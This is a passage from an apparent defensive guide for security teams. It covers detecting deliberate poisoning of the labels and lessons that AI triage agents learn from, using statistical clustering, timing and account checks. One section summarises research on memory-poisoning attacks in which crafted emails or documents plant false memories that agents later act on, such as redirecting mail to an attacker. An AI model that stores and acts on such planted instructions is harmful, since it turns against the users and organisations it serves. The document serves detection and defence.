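But intruders often have quicker options than poisoning feedback. Huntress's *Akira Hits Safe Mode* describes an August 2026 attack in which the intruders took the security software offline, so they had no need to change anyone's verdict. An attacker who can do this gains little from poisoning unless they want to come back unnoticed. No public incident report appears to describe an intruder who deliberately taught an AI triage system to misjudge later alerts.

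### What experiments on agent memory add

The evidence that poisoning can work is stronger than the evidence that anyone is doing it to a SOC. In 2026, several research groups planted false entries in the long-term memory of AI agents, the same kind of store where a triage agent keeps its lessons.

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to choose between a cautious tool and a risky one, such as inspecting a server's logs or shutting the server down immediately. The researchers added three false records to the 300 harmless ones in each agent's memory. Across ten models and three benchmarks, the agents chose the risky tool in 50.5 to 85.9 percent of tasks. With 2,000 harmless records and the same three false ones, the attack still succeeded 43.1 percent of the time.

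The MemMorph attacker needs considerable access. They must either write to the memory directly or talk to the agent as an ordinary user and get it to remember the conversation. They also need to know how the memory software rewrites entries before storing them. MemMorph describes these assumptions as realistic for open-source agents but acknowledges that they may not hold for proprietary ones. The tests covered only single decisions, but human oversight might catch some bad choices in a longer task.

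Another attack, MemGhost, needs only the victim's email address. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write one email that makes a personal assistant agent store a false memory. The attacker never sees how the agent reacts and cannot try again. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent stored the memory, showed no sign of it in its replies to the user, and later acted on it in a new session. When the agent checked mail in the background, the attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases with GPT-5.4 and 40 of 56 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked for the mail check, the figures were 42 and 27.

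The researchers also tried five handwritten attacks for comparison, and none ever succeeded against either model, so an attacker can't simply email the agent and ask it to remember something. MemGhost was also less effective when the false memory concerned cybersecurity. The agents stored these memories almost as readily as others but acted on them less often, which the researchers attribute to the models' safety training. This might give a triage agent some protection, although a lesson that a billing domain is legitimate looks much less alarming than an instruction to weaken security.

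*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack in which an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. The false announcement about a new supplier in Marsh's case worked the same way, except that it deceived an analyst, who then taught the agent. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the false rule comes from a document that a user gives the agent along with a harmless question. The agent may store the rule and later add the attacker's account to a calendar event.

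None of these experiments used analyst feedback. The closest is *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that tampers with both an agent's memories and the experiences it forms them from. In one type of test, every record is authentic, but changes to the surrounding context lead the agent to apply a lesson too widely. In triage, an agent might similarly overgeneralize from a correct comment about one company scanner. Another type of test changes only which experiences the agent keeps. An attacker with access to a SOC might do the same by having some corrections taught to the agent and others rejected.

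The benchmark consists of controlled interventions in simulated settings, so it cannot show how often such events happen in practice. The success rates for MemMorph and MemGhost cannot show this either, because they estimate how likely an attempted attack is to work, and the prior depends on how often attacks are attempted.

### Rare, or rarely recognized?

The closest thing to a count comes from the *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by two members of OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance, and the paper ranks the same risks by estimated frequency, using 6,639 labeled incidents. Persistent memory poisoning ranked 4th in importance (plausible range 2nd to 7th) and 16th in estimated frequency (plausible range 6th to 20th).

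Memory poisoning may be rare, and the experts may overrate it. The authors acknowledge that recent reading may sway practitioners, and the striking attack papers of 2026 would have that effect. The Akira cases also fit this reading, because those attackers had easier ways to get what they wanted.

The other explanation is that poisoning happens but is seldom recorded. About 95 percent of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities. A false lesson in one company's triage agent is not a flaw in the product, so nobody would normally file it there. For it to enter any public database, someone would have to recognize that it wasn't an honest mistake, and the victim would have to publish it. The paper's favored explanation is a version of this one, that the threat is too new to appear much in incident records.

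The two rankings may not conflict. The experts scored importance, which can reflect how much damage an attack would do as well as how often it occurs, so a rare risk could still rank fourth. Neither rank can be converted into a probability, and the incident range is so wide that it excludes little except the top five places. The category also covers all kinds of agent memory, and lessons from analysts are only a small part of that.

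The best reason to suspect that manipulation is underreported comes from webmail, where researchers found far more of it once they had a method designed to detect it. But spammers had years to learn how the filters used votes. Microsoft's phishing agent has been generally available only since November 2025, so attackers have had little time to study it. Poisoning of triage agents is probably rare for now, which supports a low prior, but it is probably also harder to recognize than the console intrusions that make the news, which supports a wide range around that prior.

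### Setting a range for one team

A team can make its estimate more concrete by asking what share of its wrong labels attackers cause. If *M* is the number of wrong labels it expects attackers to cause in an average year, and *H* is the number it expects from honest error, then

prior = *M* ÷ (*M* + *H*)

The blind review and gold set supply *H*. For *M*, the team has to estimate how likely an attack is through each route and how many false labels it would produce. Here, an invented team considers only false corrections that mark phishing as harmless and teach this to the agent:

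| Route | Chance of an attack in a given year | False corrections per attack | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | 0.1% to 4% | 5 | 0.005 to 0.2 |
| Malicious insider | 0.01% to 0.5% | 10 | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| Arranged evidence (induced error) | 0.2% to 10% | 2 | 0.004 to 0.2 |
| **All routes** | | | **0.01 to 0.45** |

If honest analysts make 60 such errors a year, the prior probability that a wrong label is deliberate is between 0.01 ÷ 60.01 and 0.45 ÷ 60.45, or about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 134. Even at the high end, a wrong label with nothing else unusual about it is almost certainly an honest mistake.

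The percentages are judgments, but a team can tie them to facts about its own systems:

- **Access** mainly affects the first two rows. The team should count the accounts that can teach the agent, check how well it protects their sign-ins and recovery codes, and find out whether a second person has to approve a lesson. Tighter permissions leave the third row almost unchanged.
- **Incentive** depends on what a false label buys. An attacker gains a lot if the agent closes similar emails without human review, much less if an analyst still checks every verdict, and nothing if feedback never changes the agent's verdicts.
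- **Exposure** covers how easily attackers can find out that the system learns and put material in front of the people who teach it. A company that deals with many outside suppliers by email is more exposed than one with a short, fixed list. Public documentation also helps attackers, since it tells them what a valid correction looks like.

A clean history is only limited evidence that deliberate manipulation is unlikely. If attackers took over an analyst's account once every five years on average, a team would still have a 37 percent chance of going five years without a takeover. The history is also reliable only if the team would have noticed each takeover.

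The prior should apply to the kind of label under investigation. Suppose that 15 of the 60 honest errors concern supplier invoices, and that nearly every attacker in the table would target invoices to get money. The range for a wrong invoice label then becomes about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 34. Marsh's label would be roughly four times as likely to be deliberate as an average wrong label, before anyone examines the sign-in logs.

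Investigators should write the range down before looking into a particular case. Someone who has already seen an odd sign-in may raise the prior because of it and then count the same sign-in again as evidence. If the team has just removed an attacker from its network, a much higher prior is reasonable for labels from that period, but the team should not then count the intrusion again as evidence.

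## Test whether wrong labels cluster on particular indicators

At those odds, Marsh's label will probably never look like more than a mistake if the investigator studies it alone. To see whether other labels are wrong in the same way, the investigator can group them by indicator, an observable item tied to an alert, such as a domain, file hash, IP address, host or account. If analysts wrongly closed six alerts about one domain and almost none about similar domains, the difference needs an explanation, which could be poisoning or any of several kinds of honest mistake.

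### Why poisoned labels would cluster

An attacker who wants the SOC to ignore one domain gains nothing from mislabeling others. Extra errors take effort and give reviewers more to find. Labeling benign emails as malicious would hurt the attacker, since it trains the system to catch the emails the attacker wants it to let through.

In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton call this person the selfish attacker, who protects her own phishing sites and doesn't care what happens to anyone else's. They also describe an attacker who wants to discredit a whole service and so would try to get well-known legitimate sites marked as phishing. A test for clusters of wrong "benign" labels is meant to catch the selfish attacker and would miss the other.

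The selfish attacker may not need many labels. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) uses 100 past alerts of one type to rewrite an agent's instructions. It accepts new instructions only if the agent then escalates every alert in the set that analysts escalated. In the set about stolen password hashes, analysts had escalated 8 of the 100. If an attacker had gotten two of those eight closed as harmless, the agent could have dismissed both and still passed, because the check relies on the analysts' labels. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the labels.

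### Why honest labels cluster too

Analysts don't judge every alert afresh, so one misunderstood detection rule is enough to make their mistakes cluster. In the data that Tsegai and colleagues used, two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. An analyst who believed that such errors were always harmless would have dismissed all 220. If a few scanning addresses had caused the web-server errors, all of the analyst's wrong labels would have involved those addresses.

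Analysts also copy one another. If someone wrongly closes an alert with the note "approved file-transfer tool" and colleagues paste that note into five later alerts, one mistake produces six wrong labels. A mistake about a known scanner can affect far more alerts. Of the 2.7 million penetration-test alerts that Yang and colleagues counted, 92 percent came in early 2022 and concerned Log4j, a widely used piece of software with a serious flaw. One wrong belief about who was running those tests could have led analysts to mislabel more than two million alerts.

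A change in labeling standards can also make wrong labels seem to cluster on an indicator. Chen and colleagues give the example of an indicator that analysts escalate until the organization blocks it at the edge of the network, after which they can safely dismiss it. Judged by the old standard, the later "benign" labels would all look like errors.

The common cause can be hard to spot. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) advises courts on cases in which a nurse or doctor is suspected because many patients died. It describes an English neonatal ward where deaths appeared to rise and people began to suspect a crime. A statistician worked out when the rise had begun, and a doctor recognized the date as the day the ward changed its milk formula supplier. A SOC might similarly trace a cluster of wrong labels to a new closure template or a reputation service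 that had started returning bad data.

Honest errors can also cluster on the indicators that attackers use. When the AI agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues searched for activity around an attack alert and found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 percent of those alerts. A newly registered domain has little history, so searches about it will often find nothing. If human analysts reason as these agents did, or accept the agents' verdicts, wrong "benign" labels will cluster on new malicious domains without anyone trying to poison the system.

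### What happened on PhishTank

The main evidence that error-prone people mislabel the same items comes from PhishTank, where volunteers submit suspected phishing URLs and vote on them. Moore and Clayton collected reports on 200,908 URLs submitted between February and September 2007. Volunteers completed the voting on 176,366 of them, and 3,798 people submitted or voted. The volunteers were not SOC analysts, and phishing has changed a great deal since then, but their task was close to that of an analyst who decides whether a reported email is phishing.

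Voters rejected submissions as invalid much more often when the submitter had little experience. They rejected 44 percent of submissions from people who submitted only one URL, 30 percent from people with 2 to 10 submissions, 17 percent from those with 11 to 100, and 1.2 percent from the most active. Moore and Clayton thought that most invalid submissions were honest mistakes. Some people didn't know what phishing was and sent in links from ordinary spam. A SOC whose newest analysts handle one type of alert should therefore expect more errors on the indicators in those alerts, and should set a higher baseline error rate for them.

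Errors in voting were harder to measure, because PhishTank published who had voted on each URL and how the vote had split, but not how each person had voted. Moore and Clayton measured disagreement instead, counting a vote as disputed if the voters on that URL had not been unanimous, which happened for about 3 percent of URLs. For people who had cast fewer than 100 votes, 14 percent of votes were disputed, compared with 3.7 percent for the most active voters. The measure is rough because it counts correct votes as well as wrong ones. If nine people vote "phishing" and one votes "not phishing", all ten votes are disputed.

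To test for clustering, Moore and Clayton picked out the 161 users who had cast most of their votes on disputed URLs. They then counted how often two members of this group had voted on the same URL, and compared the total with what they would expect if the members had chosen URLs at random:

expected overlap = (votes cast by the group)² ÷ number of reports

The expected overlap was 4.66 and the observed overlap was 413, almost ninety times as high.

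Much of that gap comes from the way they chose the group. The formula assumes the group's votes were spread over all the reports, but its members qualified by voting mainly on the small disputed fraction, so they were bound to vote on the same URLs more often. A rough correction starts from the expected overlap of 4.66, which implies that the group cast about 900 votes. There were about 5,300 disputed URLs. If half of the 900 votes fell on those URLs at random, the expected overlap would be about 40, and if all of them did, it would be about 150. The observed overlap is then roughly three to ten times what chance would produce. Some of the remaining gap may be because certain URLs attracted more voters than others.

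Moore and Clayton acknowledge that the 161 users could have been working together, or even been one person with many accounts, but they think it more likely that well-meaning people made the same mistakes. That seems right, especially since PhishTank hid the running tally until after a person had voted, which made it harder to copy the majority. But *What we now know about phishing websites* (Clayton, 2008) states flatly that these users make the same mistakes, which the data don't establish. The individual votes were hidden, so nobody could check that the users had voted the same way, let alone wrongly. A SOC can usually check this, because it normally records each analyst's disposition and can have someone review it.

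The study also gives a reason to group errors by indicator as well as by person. Because 97 percent of submissions were real phishing, an attacker could build a good reputation by voting "phishing" on everything. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How effective is the wisdom of crowds as a security mechanism?* points out that the attacker could then cast a few false votes to protect their own sites. The account's overall error rate would stay low, but its errors would all concern the attacker's sites.

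### The test, step by step

1. Choose the type of indicator, the period and the list of indicators before finding out which labels are wrong. Group variants that belong together. On PhishTank, one criminal gang accounted for 120,662 submitted URLs but only 3,260 domains, so a test by URL would have scattered errors that a test by domain would gather.
2. Have reviewers check the closures for every indicator on the list with equal care, without telling them which one is under suspicion.
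3. Count wrong decisions instead of wrong labels. A bulk closure counts once. So do all the closures that an agent makes because of one lesson, such as the one it learned from Marsh.
4. Take the baseline rate for this type of alert and this direction of error from the blind review and the gold set.
5. Calculate how often honest error alone would produce at least as many wrong closures on one indicator. Do this once on the assumption that errors are independent, and again on the assumption that they are correlated within an indicator.
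6. Multiply the result by the number of indicators on the list. This gives the number that honest error would be expected to flag.

In this invented case, a SOC tests 2,000 domains that carry both harmless and malicious traffic. Analysts closed 30 alerts about each domain as benign, deciding each one separately. At the baseline error rate of 2 percent, the SOC expects an average of 0.6 wrong closures per domain. Reviewers find 6 wrong closures for one domain, which belongs to a file-sharing service.

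If errors are independent, every closure has the same 2 percent chance of being wrong, whatever happened to the others. The number of wrong closures then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least six is

P(6 or more) = the sum, for *k* from 6 to 30, of C(30, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(30 − *k*)

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* closures out of 30. The answer is about 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000. In a spreadsheet, the formula is 1 − BINOM.DIST(5, 30, 0.02, TRUE). Among 2,000 such domains, honest error would produce 0.05 clusters of this size, so the file-sharing service looks very suspicious.

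But errors on the same domain are not independent when analysts misunderstand a rule or copy an earlier note. The beta-binomial distribution allows for this by giving each domain its own error rate. Most domains have a rate close to zero, a few have a high one, and the average is still 2 percent. The correlation sets how much the rates differ. With a correlation of 0.1, once reviewers have found one wrong closure on a domain, the chance that any other closure on that domain is wrong rises from 2 percent to about 12 percent.

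For an average rate *p* and a correlation *ρ*, statistical software needs two inputs:

α = *p*(1 − *ρ*) ÷ *ρ* and β = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) ÷ *ρ*

Here they are 0.18 and 8.82. The chance of six or more wrong closures is now 2.2 percent, nearly 900 times the earlier answer, and the expected number of domains with such a cluster rises from 0.05 to about 45. The average number of errors per domain hasn't changed, but more domains have none (76 percent instead of 55 percent), so the errors are concentrated on fewer domains.

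Even a small correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation within a domain | Chance of 6 or more wrong out of 30 | Expected among 2,000 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000025 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0.022 | 45 |

A SOC can estimate the correlation between errors on the same domain by measuring how much the number of wrong closures varies across domains that nobody suspects. If errors are independent and the error rate is 2%, the variance for domains with 30 closures is 30 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.59. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + 29*ρ*. A measured variance of 2.3 is 3.9 times as large, which gives a correlation of 0.1. The estimate will be unreliable unless the SOC has reviewed closures for a few hundred domains, so the SOC should repeat the test with a higher and a lower correlation.

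The same choice of model mattered in the trial of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse convicted of murdering patients. The court's expert put the chance of so many deaths and emergencies on an innocent nurse's shifts at 1 in 342 million. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reexamines his calculation. He assumed that an incident was equally likely on every shift, whoever was working. He also multiplied together separate results from different wards, which made the figure far too small. With the wards pooled, his method gives about 1 in 3.8 million.

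Gill and colleagues then assumed that some nurses would experience more incidents than others, for example because they were quicker to call a doctor. De Berk had 14 incidents in 201 shifts, when an average nurse would have had about 3. Under this assumption, the chance of 14 or more was 1 in 49. They chose the amount of variation without measurements to base it on, so 1 in 49 is not a reliable figure either. But it shows that the tiny probability depended on an assumption that nobody had checked. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

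### Many indicators, many chances

A SOC that tests 2,000 domains for clusters of wrong labels has 2,000 chances to find a meaningless one. Green and colleagues illustrate this problem, known as multiple testing, with 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance that a day chosen in advance has eight or more events is below 1 percent, but the chance that at least one day in the year does is above 93 percent. An investigator who picks out the busiest day and then calculates the chance of eight events on that day alone will get the wrong answer, because any other day would have attracted the same attention if it had been the busiest.

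The investigator therefore has to choose the indicators before looking at the errors. If an outside tip names the file-sharing service before anyone has reviewed its closures, there is only one test, and the 2.2 percent needs no multiplication. If the team noticed the service because it had six wrong closures, all 2,000 indicators on the list count as tests. If the team also searches 2,000 each of file hashes, IP addresses, hosts and accounts for a cluster, it has run 10,000 tests, even if it reports only one.

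Teams often suspect an indicator because they have already seen errors on it. They can still run a fair test on a separate set of closures, such as those from a different month, so that the six errors that raised the suspicion don't count toward the test.

Testing fewer domains also helps. Reviewing 30 closures for each of 2,000 domains means 60,000 reviews, which few teams could manage. If the SOC tests only the 50 domains whose misclassification would do the most damage, it has 1,500 closures to review and should expect about one chance hit at a correlation of 0.1.

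The review itself can create a cluster if reviewers know what they are looking for. Gill and colleagues report that investigators in the de Berk case discarded incidents outside her shifts and relabeled some others without a clear reason. Similarly, a SOC might reopen every closure about the suspected domain and accept the others as they stand. The suspected domain would then have more known errors partly because only its closures had been rechecked.

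A test result of 2.2 percent means that honest error would produce such a cluster on 2.2 percent of domains, not that there is a 2.2 percent chance the errors were honest. Suppose an attacker has poisoned one of the 2,000 domains and the test flags it. It will be one of about 46 flagged domains, and the other 45 will have been flagged because of honest mistakes.

### Checks that separate the explanations

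To shorten that list, the SOC can look at the other labels around the cluster. An obvious starting point is whether the errors follow the detection rule or the indicator. Suppose that 20 of the 30 closures came from one rule and 10 came from others. These invented counts of wrong closures show two ways in which the same six errors could arise:

| Closures | If analysts misunderstood the rule | If the cause lies with the domain |
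|---|---|---|
| Suspected domain, this rule | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Suspected domain, other rules | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Other domains, this rule | 60 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

In the middle column, analysts get this rule wrong on every domain, so the team should retrain them or rewrite the rule. In the right-hand column, they get it wrong only on this domain. That fits poisoning, but it also fits a copied note about the domain, so the team should compare the comments and find out where the belief about the domain started. With so few closures per cell, only a large difference is meaningful.

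The team can make a broader comparison with matched indicators, which resemble the suspected one in the ways that affect honest error. For the file-sharing service, these would be other file-sharing services of about the same age, with a similar number of alerts from the same rules. The team has to pick them without looking at their error rates. If 15 to 20 percent of closures for those services are also wrong, analysts probably find file-sharing links hard to judge, and the 2 percent baseline was the wrong one to use.

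Matching also lets the team skip the beta-binomial calculation. If the suspected service is one of 21 comparable services, and honest mistakes are equally likely to fall on any of them, it will have the highest error rate by chance 1 time in 21. This works even if errors within each service are strongly correlated. It doesn't work if the team picked the service because of its high error rate, since it was then certain to rank near the top.

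The direction of the errors helps distinguish poisoning from ordinary mistakes only where both kinds of error are possible. In Tsegai and colleagues' data, one web-server rule produced 187 attack alerts and no harmless ones. The only possible error was to dismiss a real attack, so a one-way pattern there would not be evidence of poisoning. The file-sharing service carries both harmless and malicious traffic, so analysts who were merely confused about it would probably also have marked some harmless links as malicious. The team can look for such errors among the alerts that analysts escalated.

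Even then, one-way errors are weaker evidence of poisoning than they look. In the earlier invented gold set, 14 of the 20 errors ran toward "harmless". If each of the six errors on the service independently had the same 70 percent chance of running that way, all six would do so 12 percent of the time. A single shared misunderstanding could also easily push them all in one direction.

Honest analysts are also under pressure to silence alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. In that time, maintainers added exclusions, which are conditions that stop a rule from raising an alert, 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The paper estimates that 87 percent of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions are changes to rules, not dispositions, but maintainers add them for the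 same reason that analysts close alerts in bulk: the alerts are a nuisance and look harmless.

Finally, the team should work out what the triage system would learn from the six closures and who could take advantage of it. If all six involve files from one customer account on the file-sharing service, whoever controls that account benefits. If they involve unrelated customers, it is harder to see why one attacker would have wanted all six.

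Exclusions also vary in who can benefit from them. Many depend on the location or name of a program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64 percent of these by choosing a suitable filename, while another 33 percent required permission to write to a protected location. An exclusion that anyone can satisfy is dangerous, but it doesn't point to a particular suspect. A wrong label that helps only the owner of one new domain points to that owner, especially if the owner then uses the domain for an attack.

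But an attacker can gain from an error without having caused it. Nearly every wrong "benign" label helps some attacker, and criminals may keep using whatever gets through. This check is still worth doing because it can reveal errors that an attacker induced, which interviews with the analysts would miss. The timing of the labels and the accounts that made them are separate evidence.

### When an attacker spreads the errors

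An attacker who knows about this test can spread the wrong closures across more indicators. Suppose the attacker gets one wrong closure on each of six domains with 30 closures apiece, instead of six on one domain. At the 2 percent baseline, 45 percent of ordinary domains that size would have at least one wrong closure if errors were independent, so none of the six would stand out.

The team can try to regroup the domains by a shared trait, such as hosting provider or registration date, and test each group. But the group in this example would have only 6 wrong closures out of 180, when honest error would produce 3.6 on average. Even if errors were independent, six or more would occur about 15 percent of the time. The team also has to define the groups in advance, because any handful of wrong labels will share some trait if someone looks long enough.

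Criminals can find it easy to use more domains. The gang on PhishTank went through more than 3,000 in under eight months in 2007. Whether an attacker benefits from spreading wrong labels across domains depends on how the triage system learns. If the system needs many wrong labels about a domain before its verdicts change, one label on each of six domains may have no effect, and the attacker has to repeat wrong labels on the same domain, which creates a visible cluster. If the system is an agent that stores lessons, one false correction can be enough, so the attacker can spread the errors while losing little effect, and a count of wrong labels per indicator will not find them.

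The test can also miss attackers who don't spread out their errors. If errors have a correlation of 0.1, a domain would need about 20 wrong closures out of 30 to be as surprising as 6 out of 30 would be if errors were independent. A SOC whose honest errors are strongly correlated can therefore overlook a fairly large poisoned cluster. The SOC can make the test more sensitive by removing the causes of correlation, for example by clarifying a rule that analysts often misread or banning copied closure notes.

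## Check when the labels were made and by which accounts

An attacker who spreads false labels across many domains may still have entered them all within a few days or from one account. Timing and account records can therefore show a pattern that a count per indicator misses. They can also mislead, because honest mistakes are concentrated on the days when analysts close the most alerts and in the accounts of the analysts who close the most.

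### Count closures instead of days

In an invented case, an intruder was active in a company's network for two days. Reviewers checked 90 days of closed alerts about the three servers and two user accounts the intruder used, and found five that analysts had wrongly closed as benign. Analysts had closed four of the five during the intrusion.

Let *q* be the chance that any one wrong closure falls in the two-day window. If the errors are independent, then

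P(4 or more of 5) = 5 × *q*^4 × (1 − *q*) + *q*^5

If errors were equally likely on every day, *q* would be 2 ÷ 90 and the result would be about 1 in 835,000. Under that assumption, such a low probability would strongly suggest that something happened to the labels during the intrusion.

But analysts can only mislabel the alerts they receive, and 70 percent of the alerts about these servers and accounts came in the same two days because the intruder kept setting off detection rules. If analysts closed alerts as they arrived, *q* is 0.7 and the result is about 0.53, so analysts who were equally error-prone throughout the 90 days would produce this pattern slightly more often than not.

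| Share of closures in the window | Chance of 4 or more errors out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 2.2% (the calendar share) | 0.0000012 |
| 10% | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 0.007 |
| 40% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.53 |

To find out whether closures in the window were more likely to be wrong than closures outside it, the team has to compare the wrong closures with all closures about the same servers and accounts. If 70 percent of all those closures fell in the window, five errors out of five would fall there by chance 17 percent of the time. Five errors are then too few for their timing to be evidence either way, so the team can't use a result of 0.53 to clear anyone.

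Real intrusions can concentrate alerts far more than this. In one that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, the intruder set off 1,100 alerts on a database server in under four hours. The average host at the center produced 0.14 alerts in four hours and would take more than three years to produce 1,100. If analysts had mislabeled a few of that server's alerts, nearly all of the errors would probably have fallen within the intrusion, whatever their cause.

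### Fix the window before looking at the labels

1. Date the intrusion from evidence that doesn't depend on analysts' labels, such as connection logs, sign-in logs or the creation times of the intruder's files.
2. Write down the window, along with the servers and accounts that the intrusion evidence implicates.
3. Have reviewers check closures inside and outside the window with equal care.
4. Count all the closures in the window and in the whole period, treating each bulk closure as one decision.
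5. Calculate the chance of the observed pattern from the share of closures in the window.

At NCSA, the connection logs showed that the attacker reached the database at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded files two minutes later. Analysts cut the server off at 7:11. Those times give a window for the intrusion that doesn't depend on any disposition.

Many investigations can't be so precise. Yang and colleagues found a start time in only 54 percent of the center's reports on successful attacks. If the start is uncertain, the team should run the test with both the earliest and latest plausible dates and report both results. It should also save the logs early. The center keeps its connection logs for two years, and its monitoring tool loses some of the timing by combining many scans into a single alert.

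As with indicators, a team that chooses the window after seeing the errors will overstate the evidence. Suppose the team in the invented case had no intrusion date and looked for the two consecutive days with the most errors. If errors were equally likely on every day, the chance of finding four of the five errors in some two-day window would be about 0.0001, more than 80 times the chance for a window fixed in advance. Dating the intrusion from the suspicious labels has the same flaw, because the window will then always contain them.

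### Innocent reasons for a burst of errors

A surge of alerts adds closures to the window and may also make each closure less reliable. Suppose that only 20 percent of the closures in the invented case fell in the window. With a steady error rate, the chance of four or more errors there would be about 0.007, which is fairly strong evidence against a steady rate. But if tired analysts make mistakes twice as often during a surge, a third of all errors should fall in the window, and the chance rises to 0.045. A SOC can estimate this effect from earlier surges unrelated to an intrusion, such as one caused by a faulty rule.

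Shift changes can distort the recorded times. Green and colleagues note that some hospitals officially record deaths during the night shift only when a doctor is present at the start of the morning shift. Other records round the time of death to the hour. Something similar happens in a SOC if the night analyst leaves doubtful alerts open and the morning analyst closes them all at eight o'clock. The closures then cluster at eight under the morning analyst's name, although the alerts came in overnight and someone else may have done most of the work. Comparing when each alert came in, when somebody first opened it and when it was closed will usually reveal this pattern.

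The day of the week also matters. Analysts at NCSA discovered attacks most often on Mondays and least often on Sundays. If a SOC works through a weekend backlog on Monday, a window that includes Monday should be compared with other Mondays. A comparison with the month before or after is weaker because a new rule, a new tool or a staffing change may have altered the error rate.

### Hindsight bias

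People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which is called hindsight bias. An analyst who closed an alert about an unusual sign-in on Tuesday may have had no reason to suspect the sign-in. Once it is traced to an intruder on Friday, closing the alert looks negligent or even deliberate.

The team should therefore decide separately whether the label was wrong and whether the mistake needs a special explanation. A reviewer may use everything the investigation has since uncovered for the first decision, but should see only what the analyst could have seen at the time for the second. That means restoring the reputation scores and search results as they stood on Tuesday, because a domain that had a clean record then may be on block lists now.

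Uneven rechecking can make errors appear to cluster in time, just as it can make them appear to cluster on a suspected domain. Suppose that 20 percent of closures fall in the window and analysts are equally accurate throughout. If reviewers recheck every closure in the window but only one in ten of the others, about 71 percent of the errors they find will be in the window, so finding four out of five there would not be unusual. Reviewers can also create a similar cluster by marking doubtful cases "wrong" inside the window and "right" outside it.

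Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists judged whether a child had died by homicide or accident. They all had the same autopsy findings, but their conclusions depended partly on the child's race and on who had been caring for the child. Whether the pathologists should have considered those facts is controversial. In a timing test, however, a reviewer who uses the intrusion date to decide that a label is wrong biases the data toward the expected result. Biased collection of incidents was one reason the court's probability in the de Berk case was so extremely low, and Green and colleagues think the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25.

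They say warning people about bias doesn't prevent it, and recommend dividing the work instead. A lead investigator knows the whole case and gives each specialist only the material they need. In a SOC, the lead investigator can mix closures from inside and outside the window and shift all the timestamps in each case by the same random number of days. Reviewers still see the order of events but can't tell which cases belong to the intrusion. If the time of day or day of the week matters to the verdict, the shift should be a whole number of weeks.

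### Attackers who prepare early

Checking labels from a short window around the intrusion is appropriate for an attacker like the Akira group, which closed reports to hide an attack in progress. An attacker who wants to teach a triage system something false has to act earlier, because the system must have the false lesson in memory before the email that exploits it arrives. In Marsh's case, the preparation began a week before the label was made.

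The attacker who broke into the NCSA database had scanned the center's network on five days about a month earlier. The scans covered at least 175 hosts, including the later victim, and raised five alerts. This was reconnaissance, and nothing suggests that anyone tried to influence a label, but a month of preparation is plenty of time to teach a system something false.

Extending the window backward makes errors more likely to fall inside it by chance. If it covers 45 of the 90 days and closures are spread evenly, at least four of five errors will fall inside it 19 percent of the time. A window long enough to include a patient attacker's preparation may therefore be too long for such a result to be surprising.

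A better approach for early poisoning is to start with an alert that the system misjudged during the intrusion and work backward. The investigator looks for the lesson, training label or investigation rate that influenced the verdict, then finds out who supplied it and when. With Microsoft's phishing agent, the investigator can begin with the explanation attached to the verdict and the stored feedback. This approach avoids guessing how far ahead the attacker planned, but it works only if the system has kept enough history to reconstruct its verdict. That history may be missing for a classifier that engineers have since retrained.

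### What account records can show

Account records are most useful for separating an honest error from a stolen account. Each of the following signs deserves a check, but each also has an ordinary explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar device or session | New laptop, travel or a different remote-access connection | Sign-in logs, device inventory, help-desk tickets |
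| Closure without opening the evidence | Bulk closure, or the analyst read the evidence in another tool | Console activity log, search history in the other tools |
| Work outside the assigned queue | Covering for a colleague or answering a request for help | Shift roster, history of alert assignments |
| New permissions shortly before the closure | New job, promotion or temporary project | Directory audit log showing who granted them, approval ticket |
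| Shared or automated account | Several analysts or a script use it legitimately | Session identifiers, run history of the script |

A normal sign-in doesn't rule out a stolen session. After a user signs in, the browser holds a token that proves it, and a thief who copies the token can act as the user without signing in again. The sign-in log may then contain only the analyst's genuine sign-in. The investigator should check whether the same session was active from two devices or network addresses at once, and whether there is proof that the analyst was elsewhere when the labels were made.

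The quickest check is often to ask the person whose account was used, as Huntress did through its customer in the Akira case. It is safer to ask by phone or in person, because an intruder may be reading the analyst's messages. If the analyst remembers closing the alert and is telling the truth, an intruder didn't close it. Not remembering is weak evidence either way, because some closures take only a minute.

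These signs have no known rates among honest closures, but a SOC can measure the rates by running the same checks on a random sample of correct closures. If analysts closed a third of those alerts without opening the evidence, then unopened evidence in a suspicious closure means little. An unknown device is much more informative if none of several hundred correct closures came from one.

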